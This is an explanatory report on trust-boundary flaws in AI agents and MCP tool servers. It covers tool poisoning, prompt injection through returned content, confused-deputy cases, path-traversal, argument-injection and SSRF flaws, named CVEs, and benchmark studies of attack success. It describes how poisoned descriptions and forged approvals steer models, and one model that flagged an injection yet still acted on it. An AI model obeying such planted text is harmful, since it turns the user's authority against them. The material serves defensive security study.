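# Trust-boundary flaws in AI agent tools and plugins, and why they recur

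## What is a trust boundary between an agent, its tools and its plugins?

A trust boundary is a point in a computer system where data, authority or code passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. A bank's website has one between the customer's browser and the account database. A customer can type anything into a form, so the bank's software checks each entry before acting on it. AI agents have many trust boundaries because an agent gets most of its abilities from software that other people wrote.

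An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that reads a file, runs a command or queries a database. A plugin is an installable package that adds tools, instructions or settings to an agent. Some plugins, known as skills, consist mainly of written instructions. The agent loads these into the model's context, which is the text from which the model produces its next output.

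Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the component on the agent's side that connects to one server. The application that contains the clients is the host. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example of a host. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits when the maintainers released the current version of the standard in July 2026.

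A flaw at a trust boundary is a missing or faulty check. The check is meant to enforce a security rule, or "invariant" in the technical literature, that must hold whichever path through the code reaches the boundary. An example is "This agent writes only inside the project folder."

### One request, from the user to the disk and back

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to summarise the newest issue in the team's tracker, then correct the file it mentions. An issue is a bug report or a request, and almost anyone can post one on a public project. The agent has two MCP servers. One runs on the internet and connects to the issue tracker, and the other runs on the programmer's machine and edits files. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) has a diagram of much the same arrangement.

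Before the model can use either server, each client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. The server's developer wrote all of this, and the host places it in the model's context, where it can influence the model much as the user's own words do. In a tool poisoning attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. A server may also attach annotations, such as a hint that a tool is read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The host should therefore decide which servers to trust. But Model Context Protocol (2026) conceded in a March post on annotations that most clients trust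 any server the user has chosen to install and make no finer distinctions.

The user's request now reaches the model, which responds with a tool call containing the name of the issue-reading tool and some arguments. The model wrote the call, but it carries the user's authority. The host should check the call, since it enforces security policy and handles consent in the Model Context Protocol architecture. The standard requires servers to validate inputs and control access ("must"), but only recommends that the client side show the arguments to the user and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations ("should"). Two compliant hosts can therefore differ a good deal in how much they ask the user.

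The client then sends the call to the tracker's server with an access token, a string of characters showing that the user has authorised the access. The server must check that the arguments make sense and that this caller may see this issue. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that a server must refuse any token that was not issued for it. Otherwise a token meant for one service would also give access to another.

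A tool call that the user wanted may return text written by a stranger, such as an issue filed on a project. Servers must sanitise what they return, and clients should validate results before passing them to the model, but it is hard to know how to do either for a paragraph of prose. A schema can confirm that a field holds a date or a piece of text, but not that the text contains no instructions. The resulting failure, in which a model follows instructions in text it was given as data, is called prompt injection.

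Next the model issues the edit call, with a file path and the new text as arguments. Those arguments reflect the user's request for a correction, the stranger's choice of file, and the model's own composition of the call. The host should check the call again, and the client then passes it to the local file server, which usually runs under the programmer's own account. The operating system checks whether that account may write to the file, but it has no record of who suggested the path. The file server is therefore the last program that can restrict edits to the project folder. If its developer left out that check, the call could change any file the programmer can change.

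Finally, the server reports success, the client returns the report to the model, and the model writes its summary for the user. The summary also deserves some suspicion because it is based on text from an untrusted source. The user may rely on it when approving the next action, so the host has good reason to show the actual edit too.

MCP is designed to keep servers apart. The host keeps the full conversation history, and a server should not be able to read all of it or look into another server. This isolates the servers as programs, but it does little about the model, which reads the issue from one server and then writes a call to the other. The March post therefore treats risk as a property of the whole session. Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on which other tools the agent has.

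### The boundaries by name

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, named seven key boundaries. The example above crosses some of them, and a slightly more complex setup would cross all seven.

| Boundary | What crosses it | In the programmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content to context | Web pages, emails, documents, issues | The stranger's issue reaches the model |
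| Retrieval to agent | Passages that a search of stored documents returns | An old design note turns up because it resembles the request |
| Memory to session | Notes that the agent saved earlier | A preference from last week shapes today's edit |
| Agent to tool | The name and arguments of a call | The agent asks the tracker for the issue |
| Agent to runtime | Commands, code and file operations | The edit reaches the disk |
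| Agent to agent | Tasks, messages and results | A second agent reviews the edit |
| Registry to developer | Plugins, skills and software packages | The programmer installs the file server from a public catalogue |

The list is written from the agent's point of view, so it has no separate entry for the requirement that a server identify its callers. That requirement belongs under the agent-to-tool boundary, where it is easy to overlook.

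Memory and registries also let an attacker insert something that takes effect later. Truong-Le and colleagues separate the moment of insertion from the moment of effect, and the two may happen in different components. A note that looked harmless when the agent saved it can affect a later session. Similarly, a programmer who inspects a plugin before installing it has inspected only one version. Pinning the plugin to the reviewed version keeps later changes from arriving unseen.

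### The confused deputy

If the file server edits a file outside the project because a stranger named it in an issue, security engineers would call the server a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The standard example comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

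Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its engineers made the compiler write these to a file in SYSX and gave it permission to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

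Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing names in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and the directory's name did not yet exist when the programmers wrote that code. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct until the engineers granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. The same thing can happen to an agent's tool, without any change to its code, when somebody connects a second tool or widens an account's permissions.

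Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two, but some applications soon needed authority from more than two sources.

The general term for this arrangement is ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system grants or denies the request according to who is running the program or what role it has. Unix and Windows mostly work this way. The file name comes from one party and the permission from another, and the system doesn't link the two.

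A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and permits some use of it. In Hardy's capability version, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the customer hands over another for the debugging output. The customer has no capability for the billing file to hand over, and typing the file's name doesn't give the compiler access to it. The compiler's programmer therefore doesn't have to remember to add a permission check. This protection depends on a correct implementation, and a program can still misuse a capability that it properly holds.

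The Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly passes names. Since the July 2026 version, the protocol has kept no session between calls, so a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. For servers with a login, the MCP guidance is that "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. If a server has no login, anyone who holds the identifier can use the basket, so under the guidance the identifier should be hard to guess and should expire.

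### Why an agent is an unusual deputy

An agent fits Hardy's description well enough, since it carries the user's authority and acts on text from other people. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so its engineers could at least hope to attach the right authority to each. That is harder with an agent, because the model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's issue as a single stream of text.

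In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older flaw. In SQL injection, text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this at the root with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data, so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, in which an applicant hides a line telling the model to approve the application. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that designers can reduce the risk and the damage but may never remove the cause.

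That last part is an unproven judgment based on how current models work. Researchers are training models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, and developers can mark outside text as data. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder. Either way, the practical advice is to put the decisive checks in ordinary software around the model. That software can refuse every write outside the project folder, whatever the model has just read.

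Many flaws in agents therefore have little to do with the model. A file server that accepts any path is insecure even if the model behaves perfectly, and its developer can repair it with an ordinary software fix.

### How a flaw becomes public

Outsiders learn about these flaws largely through a reporting system that is much older than agents. Typically, a researcher finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who may be a company or volunteers, and they prepare a patch, a corrected version of the code. Cogent, a security company, describes a 90-day limit, after which the researcher may publish the details even if no patch exists. The maintainers generally announce the flaw in an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and usually the fix.

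Many flaws also receive a CVE, a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number. The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* explains that a CVE Numbering Authority assigns the identifier and adds a description and references. Large vendors such as Microsoft and Google are numbering authorities, so a company may write the official description of its own mistake. The identifier can come before or after the patch. *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE, covers the three states of a record: reserved (the number exists but the details are not yet public), published and rejected. A record can also carry a "disputed" tag, temporarily or indefinitely. Some advisories never get a CVE, so a count of CVEs will miss them.

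Two further labels, CWE and CVSS, describe the flaw. CWE is the standard catalogue of types of software weakness. A file server that lets a path lead outside its folder is classed as "path traversal", and the confused deputy has its own entry. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counting as critical. The basic score depends on set questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the software over a network and whether the attack needs an account. It doesn't account for how many people run the software.

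NIST, the American standards agency, maintains the US National Vulnerability Database and used to aim to add such details to every CVE. It gave up that aim in April 2026, after submissions had risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). SC Media's *NIST overhauls National Vulnerability Database operations amidst record CVE growth* reports that NIST now gives priority to flaws in the government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, in federal government software and in software classed as critical. The rest stay in the database without prompt analysis, and NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one. The type and score recorded for a flaw in a small plugin or MCP server may therefore come from the numbering authority alone.

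The number of CVEs has kept growing. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gave a forecast of 96,000 CVEs for 2026 and attributed the increase to AI-assisted research. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count had already passed 100,000 by 18 November.

A patch fully fixes a flaw only if it restores the security rule. Suppose the file server's maintainers add the missing folder check to the editing tool but overlook the renaming tool, which also writes to the disk. The renaming tool is a sibling path, a second route in the same program to the same sensitive operation. The patch is an incomplete fix because it stops the reported attack but the rule can still be broken. Whoever notices will file a new report, which may lead to a new advisory and a new CVE, and readers can't tell from the two CVE numbers alone that the flaws are related.

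## How does outside text come to steer an agent's tools?

A language model writes a tool call as it writes everything else, based on the text in its context. That text might include the user's request, a dozen tool descriptions and an issue from the tracker. The model produces the name of a tool and then a value for each argument. The host executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces an answer instead of another call.

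Outside text can therefore affect which tool the model picks, what arguments it passes, and whether it makes another call at all. Much of this influence is what the user wants, but attacks reach the tools by the same route. The programmer who asked for a fix expects the issue to determine which file the agent edits, so a path that a stranger typed should end up as an argument.

Prompt injection is hard to define as "an instruction hidden in data" because the injected text doesn't need to look like a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real, and the agent can't determine that from the email alone. An agent that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine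 approvals.

### Returned content, tool descriptions and other servers

An attack through content that a tool returns can succeed even if the tool works perfectly and its developer is honest. The attacker only has to write somewhere the tool will read. Web pages and public issues are obvious places, but logs and statistics also contain text written by strangers. Matomo, which makes web analytics software, warns in its *Security considerations for the MCP Server* that visitors can influence page titles, referrer addresses and search keywords. If a site's owner asks an agent what people searched for last week, one row of the data the tool returns may be an instruction that a visitor wrote for the model.

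In tool poisoning, the attacker's text is in the context before the user asks for anything, and the model reads it as documentation. The poisoned tool doesn't have to run. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that poses as a background security check and whose description sets a rule for all file operations. When the user later asks for a new file, the model follows the rule and uses a trusted tool to read a private file that the task doesn't require. The log shows only calls to trusted tools, so a host that asks for permission before running an unfamiliar tool would not prompt the user.

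That example can also involve two servers, one supplying the description and the other the file tool, because MCP separates servers from each other but not within the model's context. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) lists two more ways for one server to interfere with another. In tool shadowing, a server offers a tool with the same name as another server's tool, or a similar description, and receives calls meant for the original. In what the paper calls context bleed, information from one server's results ends up in a request to a different server. The paper's list of 23 attack types comes from published research, so it is little evidence of how often these attacks happen.

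Influence across servers is hard to defend against because the server whose tool is misused receives what looks like an ordinary call, well formed and from a client with valid credentials. Only the host receives both servers' text, so a check on the combination has to go there. Willison (2025) calls one particularly bad combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. These can be spread across several servers, and sometimes one server has all three.

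### A confused deputy in a shipped product

Kong makes an API gateway, software that manages the requests sent to a company's services. Its Konnect MCP server lets an assistant query the gateway's configuration, traffic and analytics. In July 2026 Kong published CVE-2026-13341, the record of a flaw that Eli Ainhorn of Noma Security found in that server. The record's title, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13341* (2026), attributes the flaw to "Untrusted Analytics Data".

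*PT-2026-55525 · Kong · Kong Konnect Mcp Server* (Positive Technologies, 2026) reports that the Kong Konnect MCP server did not properly validate content before returning it to the model. An attacker could place text in data that the agent would later read. The agent might then treat that text as instructions and use the agent's permissions to send Konnect requests the user had not asked for, which could expose sensitive data.

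This is the same kind of flaw as in Hardy's Tymshare compiler. The severity score of 7.4 assumes an attacker with no account, while the agent has whatever access its owner gave it. But the compiler used any file name it received, whereas this attack works only if the text changes what the model does, which it may not do every time. The score also assumes that a user does something to set off the attack, and it counts only the loss of confidential data, not changes to the data.

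Kong fixed the flaw in version 1.0.0, but the CVE record doesn't describe the change, so it's unclear how strong the fix is. A filter on the returned text would make the attack harder, while a limit on which requests the server will send would still work if the model were misled again. OffSeq, a security site that tracks attacks, had recorded no evidence of exploitation as of 14 November 2026. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-13341* page describes the flaw as remote code execution, but the CVE record lists only unintended API requests. Kong has since deprecated this version of the server and directs users to its remote MCP server.

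### How often does a poisoned description work?

MCPTox, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, was the first large test of tool poisoning. They added poisoned tools to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, which had 353 tools in all. The servers themselves were not malicious, so the results show how often an attack works once a poisoned tool is present, not how common such tools are. An attack counted as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

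Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5 per cent, and the highest was 72.8 per cent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused outright most often, but in less than 3 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the poisoned text.

Attacks that altered an argument succeeded most often, at an average rate of 46.7 per cent. In these attacks, the model calls the tool the user wanted but with one wrong value, such as a different recipient for an email. Attacks that got the model to make an unrelated call succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7 per cent when the tool was presented as a background process. A reviewer who checks only the name of each tool called would miss the altered arguments.

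Wang and colleagues also moved attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for injection through tool results, into tool descriptions. These almost never worked. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, they succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, against 41.8 per cent for the texts written for MCPTox. The researchers think this is partly because a tool's result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many present from the start. They tested only one model, with reasoning on and off, but the gap suggests that a defence tested on tool results may not stop attacks in descriptions.

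MCPTox recorded the call the model chose without carrying it out. It also ran every model through the same pipeline, so it could not show whether other software around the model would have stopped the attack.

### Does the framework stop anything?

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that passes tool descriptions to the model and carries out the model's calls. The framework would be a natural place for a check. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, a study presented in November, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested eleven frameworks and OpenAI's API without a framework. They ran the same 18 models and 45 attack scenarios through each of these twelve setups, for 9,720 combinations. If a model resists the attacks in every setup, the resistance probably comes from the model, but if many models resist in only one framework, something in that framework is responsible.

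The scenarios come from a catalogue of 25 classes of attack. Shaikh and Montaruli put two attacks in separate classes if they differ in their root cause or in where the text enters. For example, an attack through a tool's description is in a different class from one through the schema of its arguments, which the model reads when it fills them in. Seven of the classes are new. The scenarios cover 23 of the 25 classes, and more than half of the scenarios use the description, because every framework passes it to the model. Four scenarios are weaker tests than their names suggest, because their poisoned text mentions a mechanism such as streaming or notifications without using it. They therefore measure whether the model acts on the claim.

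In each run the agent had a legitimate server with five tools, a malicious server, a harmless request from the user and a folder containing a fake secret. Shaikh and Montaruli counted the agent as vulnerable if it made a call that served the attack, or if their own web server received a request from it. That happened in 22.9 per cent of the runs that produced a verdict. The secret reached the web server in 255 of the 2,113 vulnerable runs, and in another 487 the agent contacted the web server without delivering the secret. Most of the other calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server that sent nothing on, so the set-up partly explains the low count of stolen secrets.

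| Framework | Vulnerable runs, of those with a verdict | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 37 of 810 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 123 of 742 | 16.6% |
| Haystack | 189 of 808 | 23.4% |
| Google ADK | 189 of 806 | 23.4% |
| Semantic Kernel | 172 of 726 | 23.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 195 of 810 | 24.1% |
| LangChain | 192 of 792 | 24.2% |
| DSPy | 190 of 754 | 25.2% |
| No framework (OpenAI API) | 200 of 792 | 25.3% |
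| Agno | 190 of 742 | 25.6% |
| CrewAI | 179 of 685 | 26.1% |
| smolagents | 257 of 748 | 34.4% |

The results for eight of the eleven frameworks are within two points of the result with no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the source code and found that none of the frameworks deliberately checks the content of a description.

The exceptions come from how each framework handles tools. Pydantic AI doesn't allow two tools with the same name, and 14 scenarios reuse the name of a legitimate tool. This decided the outcome of 250 runs before any model saw the text. Without those runs, Pydantic AI's rate is 25.0 per cent, the same as the other frameworks'. With AG2, the model still writes the outgoing call requested in a poisoned description, but the framework rarely completes it. AG2 may be just as bad at completing calls that the user wants, since the study didn't measure how well the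 agents did ordinary work. With smolagents, the model writes program code and sees tools as code objects with comments. Shaikh and Montaruli think this sidesteps safety training based on the usual format.

Some of the other figures may be too high, because duplicate tool names might have stopped some of the attacks in practice. In five frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, the adapter would have failed or dropped one of the two tools, so the researchers' test code merged the lists and kept the malicious version. The pooled rates also hide differences between models. Across the eight ordinary frameworks and the bare interface, the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 points, while the median spread for a model was 10.2. The framework may therefore still matter to a developer who has already chosen a model.

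Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that checks tool descriptions for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios, and some of those it missed don't use the description at all. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of which merely told the model to use a neighbouring tool instead, which is good documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five disclosures. The organisations rejected all five, mostly on the grounds that the check belonged elsewhere or that users should connect only to servers they trust.

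The tests ended on 24 July 2026, four days before the current version of MCP came out. That version is unlikely to have filled the gap. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new version moves enforcement from the protocol towards the developers who use it.

### What changes when only the architecture varies?

*AGENT-FENCE* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent architectures. Architecture here means how the agent plans and retries, what it writes to memory, how it reaches its tools and how it delegates work. Each agent answered research questions over many turns while the researchers gradually introduced attacks from 14 classes. They recorded a security break when the logs showed, for instance, an unauthorised tool call, an action on the wrong party's authority, or a planted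 goal in the agent's memory. They counted a wrong answer only if they could trace it to the attack in the logs.

The average break rate ranged from 29 per cent for LangGraph to 51 per cent for AutoGPT. The model was held constant, so the gap should reflect the agents' design. The researchers also switched off individual features in two of the agents. Removing lasting memory reduced breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35 per cent, and removing retries made the agents much less exposed to attacks that run up costs.

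The figures for individual attack classes are less reliable, because the paper's table and text disagree. The table marks all eight architectures as breaking in at least 30 per cent of runs under direct prompt injection, but the text puts the rate below 20 per cent. For confusion over authorisation, the text gives an average of 54 per cent, but the table marks only one architecture as reaching 30 per cent.

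The results for CrewAI and LlamaIndex were two points apart in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools and 14 points apart in AgentFence (48 and 34 per cent), probably because the two studies tested different parts of the agent. Shaikh and Montaruli gave each agent one request, and a tool's description reaches the model in much the same way whatever the framework. AgentFence ran for many turns, so a planted sentence could enter the agent's memory and affect later plans. Architecture seems to affect how far the text spreads within the agent more than whether it gets in.

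### Would a better model remove the problem?

The best evidence for this idea is in the November study, where the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Amazon Nova Pro was vulnerable in 49.7 per cent of runs and Claude Fable 5 in 0.4 per cent (2 of 465). Anthropic's Sonnet model improved from 14.5 per cent in version 4.5 to 1.9 per cent in version 5, but Mistral Large 3 was vulnerable about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. MCPTox had found that more capable models were often easier to attack. Qwen3-8b, for example, went from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent when its reasoning mode was on. That finding fairly described the models of 2024 and early 2025, but it no longer holds as a general rule.

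A model can also recognise an attack and fail to resist it. In 4 of the 10 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable, it identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

The larger difficulty is that all these attacks were fixed in advance and based on published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may do well partly because it saw similar attacks in training. Real attackers can also revise their attacks, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the effect of this on an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked it only to read and summarise. Fixed emails got the assistant to send an unauthorised reply in 0.67 per cent of cases. A second copy of the model then acted as the attacker and rewrote the emails in response to feedback, with up to 15 attempts in each of three parallel runs. The attacker succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150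 scenarios. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, from 63.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 to 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro.

Most of the successful emails disguised a false claim of permission as something the user had said earlier, and the assistant had no way to check. A near-zero score on a fixed test, such as Claude Fable 5's 0.4 per cent, is therefore weak evidence of how a model will fare against an attacker who keeps trying and adapts. The 96.7 per cent can't be applied to Claude Fable 5, because the two studies used different tasks and models.

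Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that part of the problem would remain for any model. Two situations can look identical to an agent even though the department head approved the refund in one and an attacker invented the approval in the other. The agent must then issue the refund with the same probability, p, in both, so it pays the attacker with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. A more intelligent model can't reduce both errors, because it has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

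The proof is sound, but as the paper points out, it doesn't show that such a pair of situations always exists. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's own records, the two situations no longer look the same to it. So the argument is more a reason to give agents ways to check claims than a prediction that they will always fail.

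Clear limits also help. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so, but GPT-5.2 still did in 12 per cent of cases. That limit was only a sentence in the context. If the host had held every outside message until the user approved it, it would have held those emails too.

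## What goes wrong when a tool passes its inputs on to the computer?

Once the host allows a tool call, the arguments are still only text, such as a file path, a web address or a branch name. The tool server acts on them by passing them to other software. The file system opens whatever a path leads to, and the network software connects to whatever an address leads to. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, executes any command it finds in a line of text. Each interprets text by its own rules, which a tool's schema doesn't capture.

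Command injection occurs when a developer wrongly assumes that an argument will remain data. Suppose a tool searches files by pasting a search term into a command line and passing the line to the shell. The shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so a search term that contains them can add a command. The fix is to avoid the shell, either by calling a library function or by starting the search program directly and passing it the term as a separate argument. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, recommend both methods. An agent meant to run commands, such as the open-source OpenClaw, can't avoid the problem this way and must decide which commands to allow.

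Argument injection, a closely related flaw, can happen without a shell. Many command-line programs treat a value that begins with a dash as an option, which changes what the program does. The tool therefore also has to check that the value is the kind it requires.

Path traversal flaws occur when a tool assumes that a path supplied by the caller will stay inside the intended folder. The tool lacks a check that would work out where the path really leads and refuse anything outside that folder.

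Server-side request forgery (SSRF) occurs when a developer similarly assumes that a web address leads to a suitable site. The server makes the request, and it may be able to reach machines inside a company's network that outsiders can't. Many cloud machines can also obtain their own credentials from an internal address. Whoever chooses the address can therefore use the server's network access. To prevent this, the server has to look up the name's IP address and refuse internal ones before it connects.

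### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records the history of a project's files, and a repository is a folder and that history. Anthropic maintains mcp-server-git, an MCP server that lets an agent read, search and change repositories. In 2025, researchers at the security company Cyata found three flaws in it. The server is a reference implementation, and Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told The Hacker News (2026) that it is "the one developers are expected to copy".

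The simplest flaw concerned a setting that restricts the server to one repository. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the server took the repository's path from each tool call and never compared it with the setting, so the setting gave no protection. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68145*, the server now resolves both the configured path and the requested one, and runs the Git operation only if the requested path lies within the configured one.

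The tool for creating repositories was also flawed because it accepted any folder the server could reach. The other tools worked only on existing repositories, but this one could turn a private folder into a repository and so expose it to them. The maintainers removed the tool. As Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68143* explains, the server was meant only for existing repositories, so it didn't need the tool.

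The third flaw was an argument injection. Two tools, one for comparing versions and one for switching between them, passed the caller's value straight to Git. The value was supposed to be the name of a version, but Git would also accept an option there, including one that made it overwrite a file. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68144* describes a fix in which the server rejects values that look like options and uses Git to confirm that the value names a real version. The second check is stronger because it tests for what the tool needs rather than for one known kind of bad input. He and colleagues describe this flaw as an injection of shell commands, but the advisory and the code that Cyata published both point to Git options.

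| CVE | What the flaw affected | Fixed in | Severity, CVSS 3 | Severity, CVSS 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Creating a repository | 2025.9.25 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Comparing and switching versions | 2025.12.18 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | The one-repository restriction | 2025.12.18 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The current advisories list 2025.12.18 as the fixed version. Some accounts give 2025.12.17 because the original wording of the CVE record, preserved in OSV's *CVE-2025-68145*, named that version before its release.

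The severity of the flaws is hard to judge. Cyata told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the two sets of scores differ because GitHub had adopted version 4 of CVSS, which scores flaws in finer detail. He et al. list all three flaws as critical, although no score in the table reaches 9.0, the CVSS threshold for that rating. On their own, the flaws let an attacker who could steer the model read or delete files, but the contents went into the model's context, not directly to the attacker. Cyata also showed that the attacker could run code if the agent had a second tool that could write files, as many programming agents do.

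The response was slow. Cyata sent its first report, covering the ignored restriction and the repository-creation tool, on 24 June 2025. The next day it was marked "informative", meaning it didn't count as a vulnerability needing a fix. Cyata looked for worse consequences and sent a second report on 6 July, covering the argument injection and the route to running code. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it in September, and the last fixes came on 17 December. Both reports described the same missing path check, but only the second showed how much damage it could do.

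### Why a path must be checked in the form in which it will be used

The fix for the restriction resolves both paths before comparing them because one file can have many names. In the earlier example, the file server's security rule is that the agent writes only inside the project folder. A naive check would test whether the requested path begins with the folder's name. A path can pass this check and still lead outside the folder in at least three ways.

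- The path can contain a step that means "go up one folder", so that it enters the project folder and leaves again.
- It can pass through a symbolic link, an entry in one folder that points to a place somewhere else on the disk.
- It can lead to a neighbouring folder whose name starts with the same letters, as "project-old" starts with "project".

The operating system follows each upward step and link in a path and opens the file at the end. A check that compares only the letters in the path is therefore not testing what the operating system acts on. He and colleagues give the general rule that a check on a path must use the same normalised form as the underlying tool. Normalising a path means reducing it to a single standard name, with every upward step and link worked out.

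A correct check normalises the project folder's path and the requested path, then compares them folder by folder rather than letter by letter. The server should then open the normalised path, because the operating system would have to resolve the original text again and could get a different result if somebody had changed a link in the meantime. Even with the normalised path, there can be a short gap between checking the path and opening the file, so careful programs also tell the operating system not to follow links.

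Web addresses have the same problem. A volunteer project offers an MCP server for querying sites that run CKAN, software for publishing open data. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33060* (2026) records that the server would send requests to any address a caller supplied. The maintainers added a filter in version 0.4.85, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) reports that the filter checked only the text of the host name, the part of the address that names the machine. A harmless-looking name can lead to an internal machine, just as a harmless-looking path can lead out of a folder. Version 0.4.106 fixed this second flaw.

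Host names are harder to check than paths because a host name's owner controls which address it points to. In DNS rebinding, an attacker's host name points to a public address when the server checks it, then to an internal address when the server connects. A website whose address passes the check can also respond with a redirect, which tells the server to fetch a different address.

In June 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, proposed rules for both cases in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) would have servers check the numerical address at the moment of connection and repeat the check for every redirect. It also recommends limiting a server's outgoing connections in the operating system, where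 a mistake in the server's own code can't remove the limit. The draft was one person's working document, due to expire on 3 December 2026, but its advice is sound and fairly conventional.

### The same flaw in five organisations' servers

Mohiuddin argued in May 2026 that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. By October, five organisations had fixed flaws of this type that he had reported (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*). In each case, the server took an address, or part of one, from outside and built a request from it without checking where the request would actually go.

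Google's case is the best documented, with a public advisory and a CVE. Its MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned up the parameters that callers supplied, but according to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the component that sent the requests didn't restrict redirects or check the target's IP address. A request could therefore pass the first check and still reach an internal machine. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rated its severity 8.0. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding.

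JPMorgan Chase had a documentation search server with two tools that fetched pages. One checked the site's name against a list of approved sites, while the other fetched any address it received. The second tool was therefore a sibling path that let callers avoid the check. JPMorgan had started from a copy of an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by a caller, so the bank seems to have introduced the flaw when it adapted the code. According to Mohiuddin, the bank confirmed the finding and deployed a fix.

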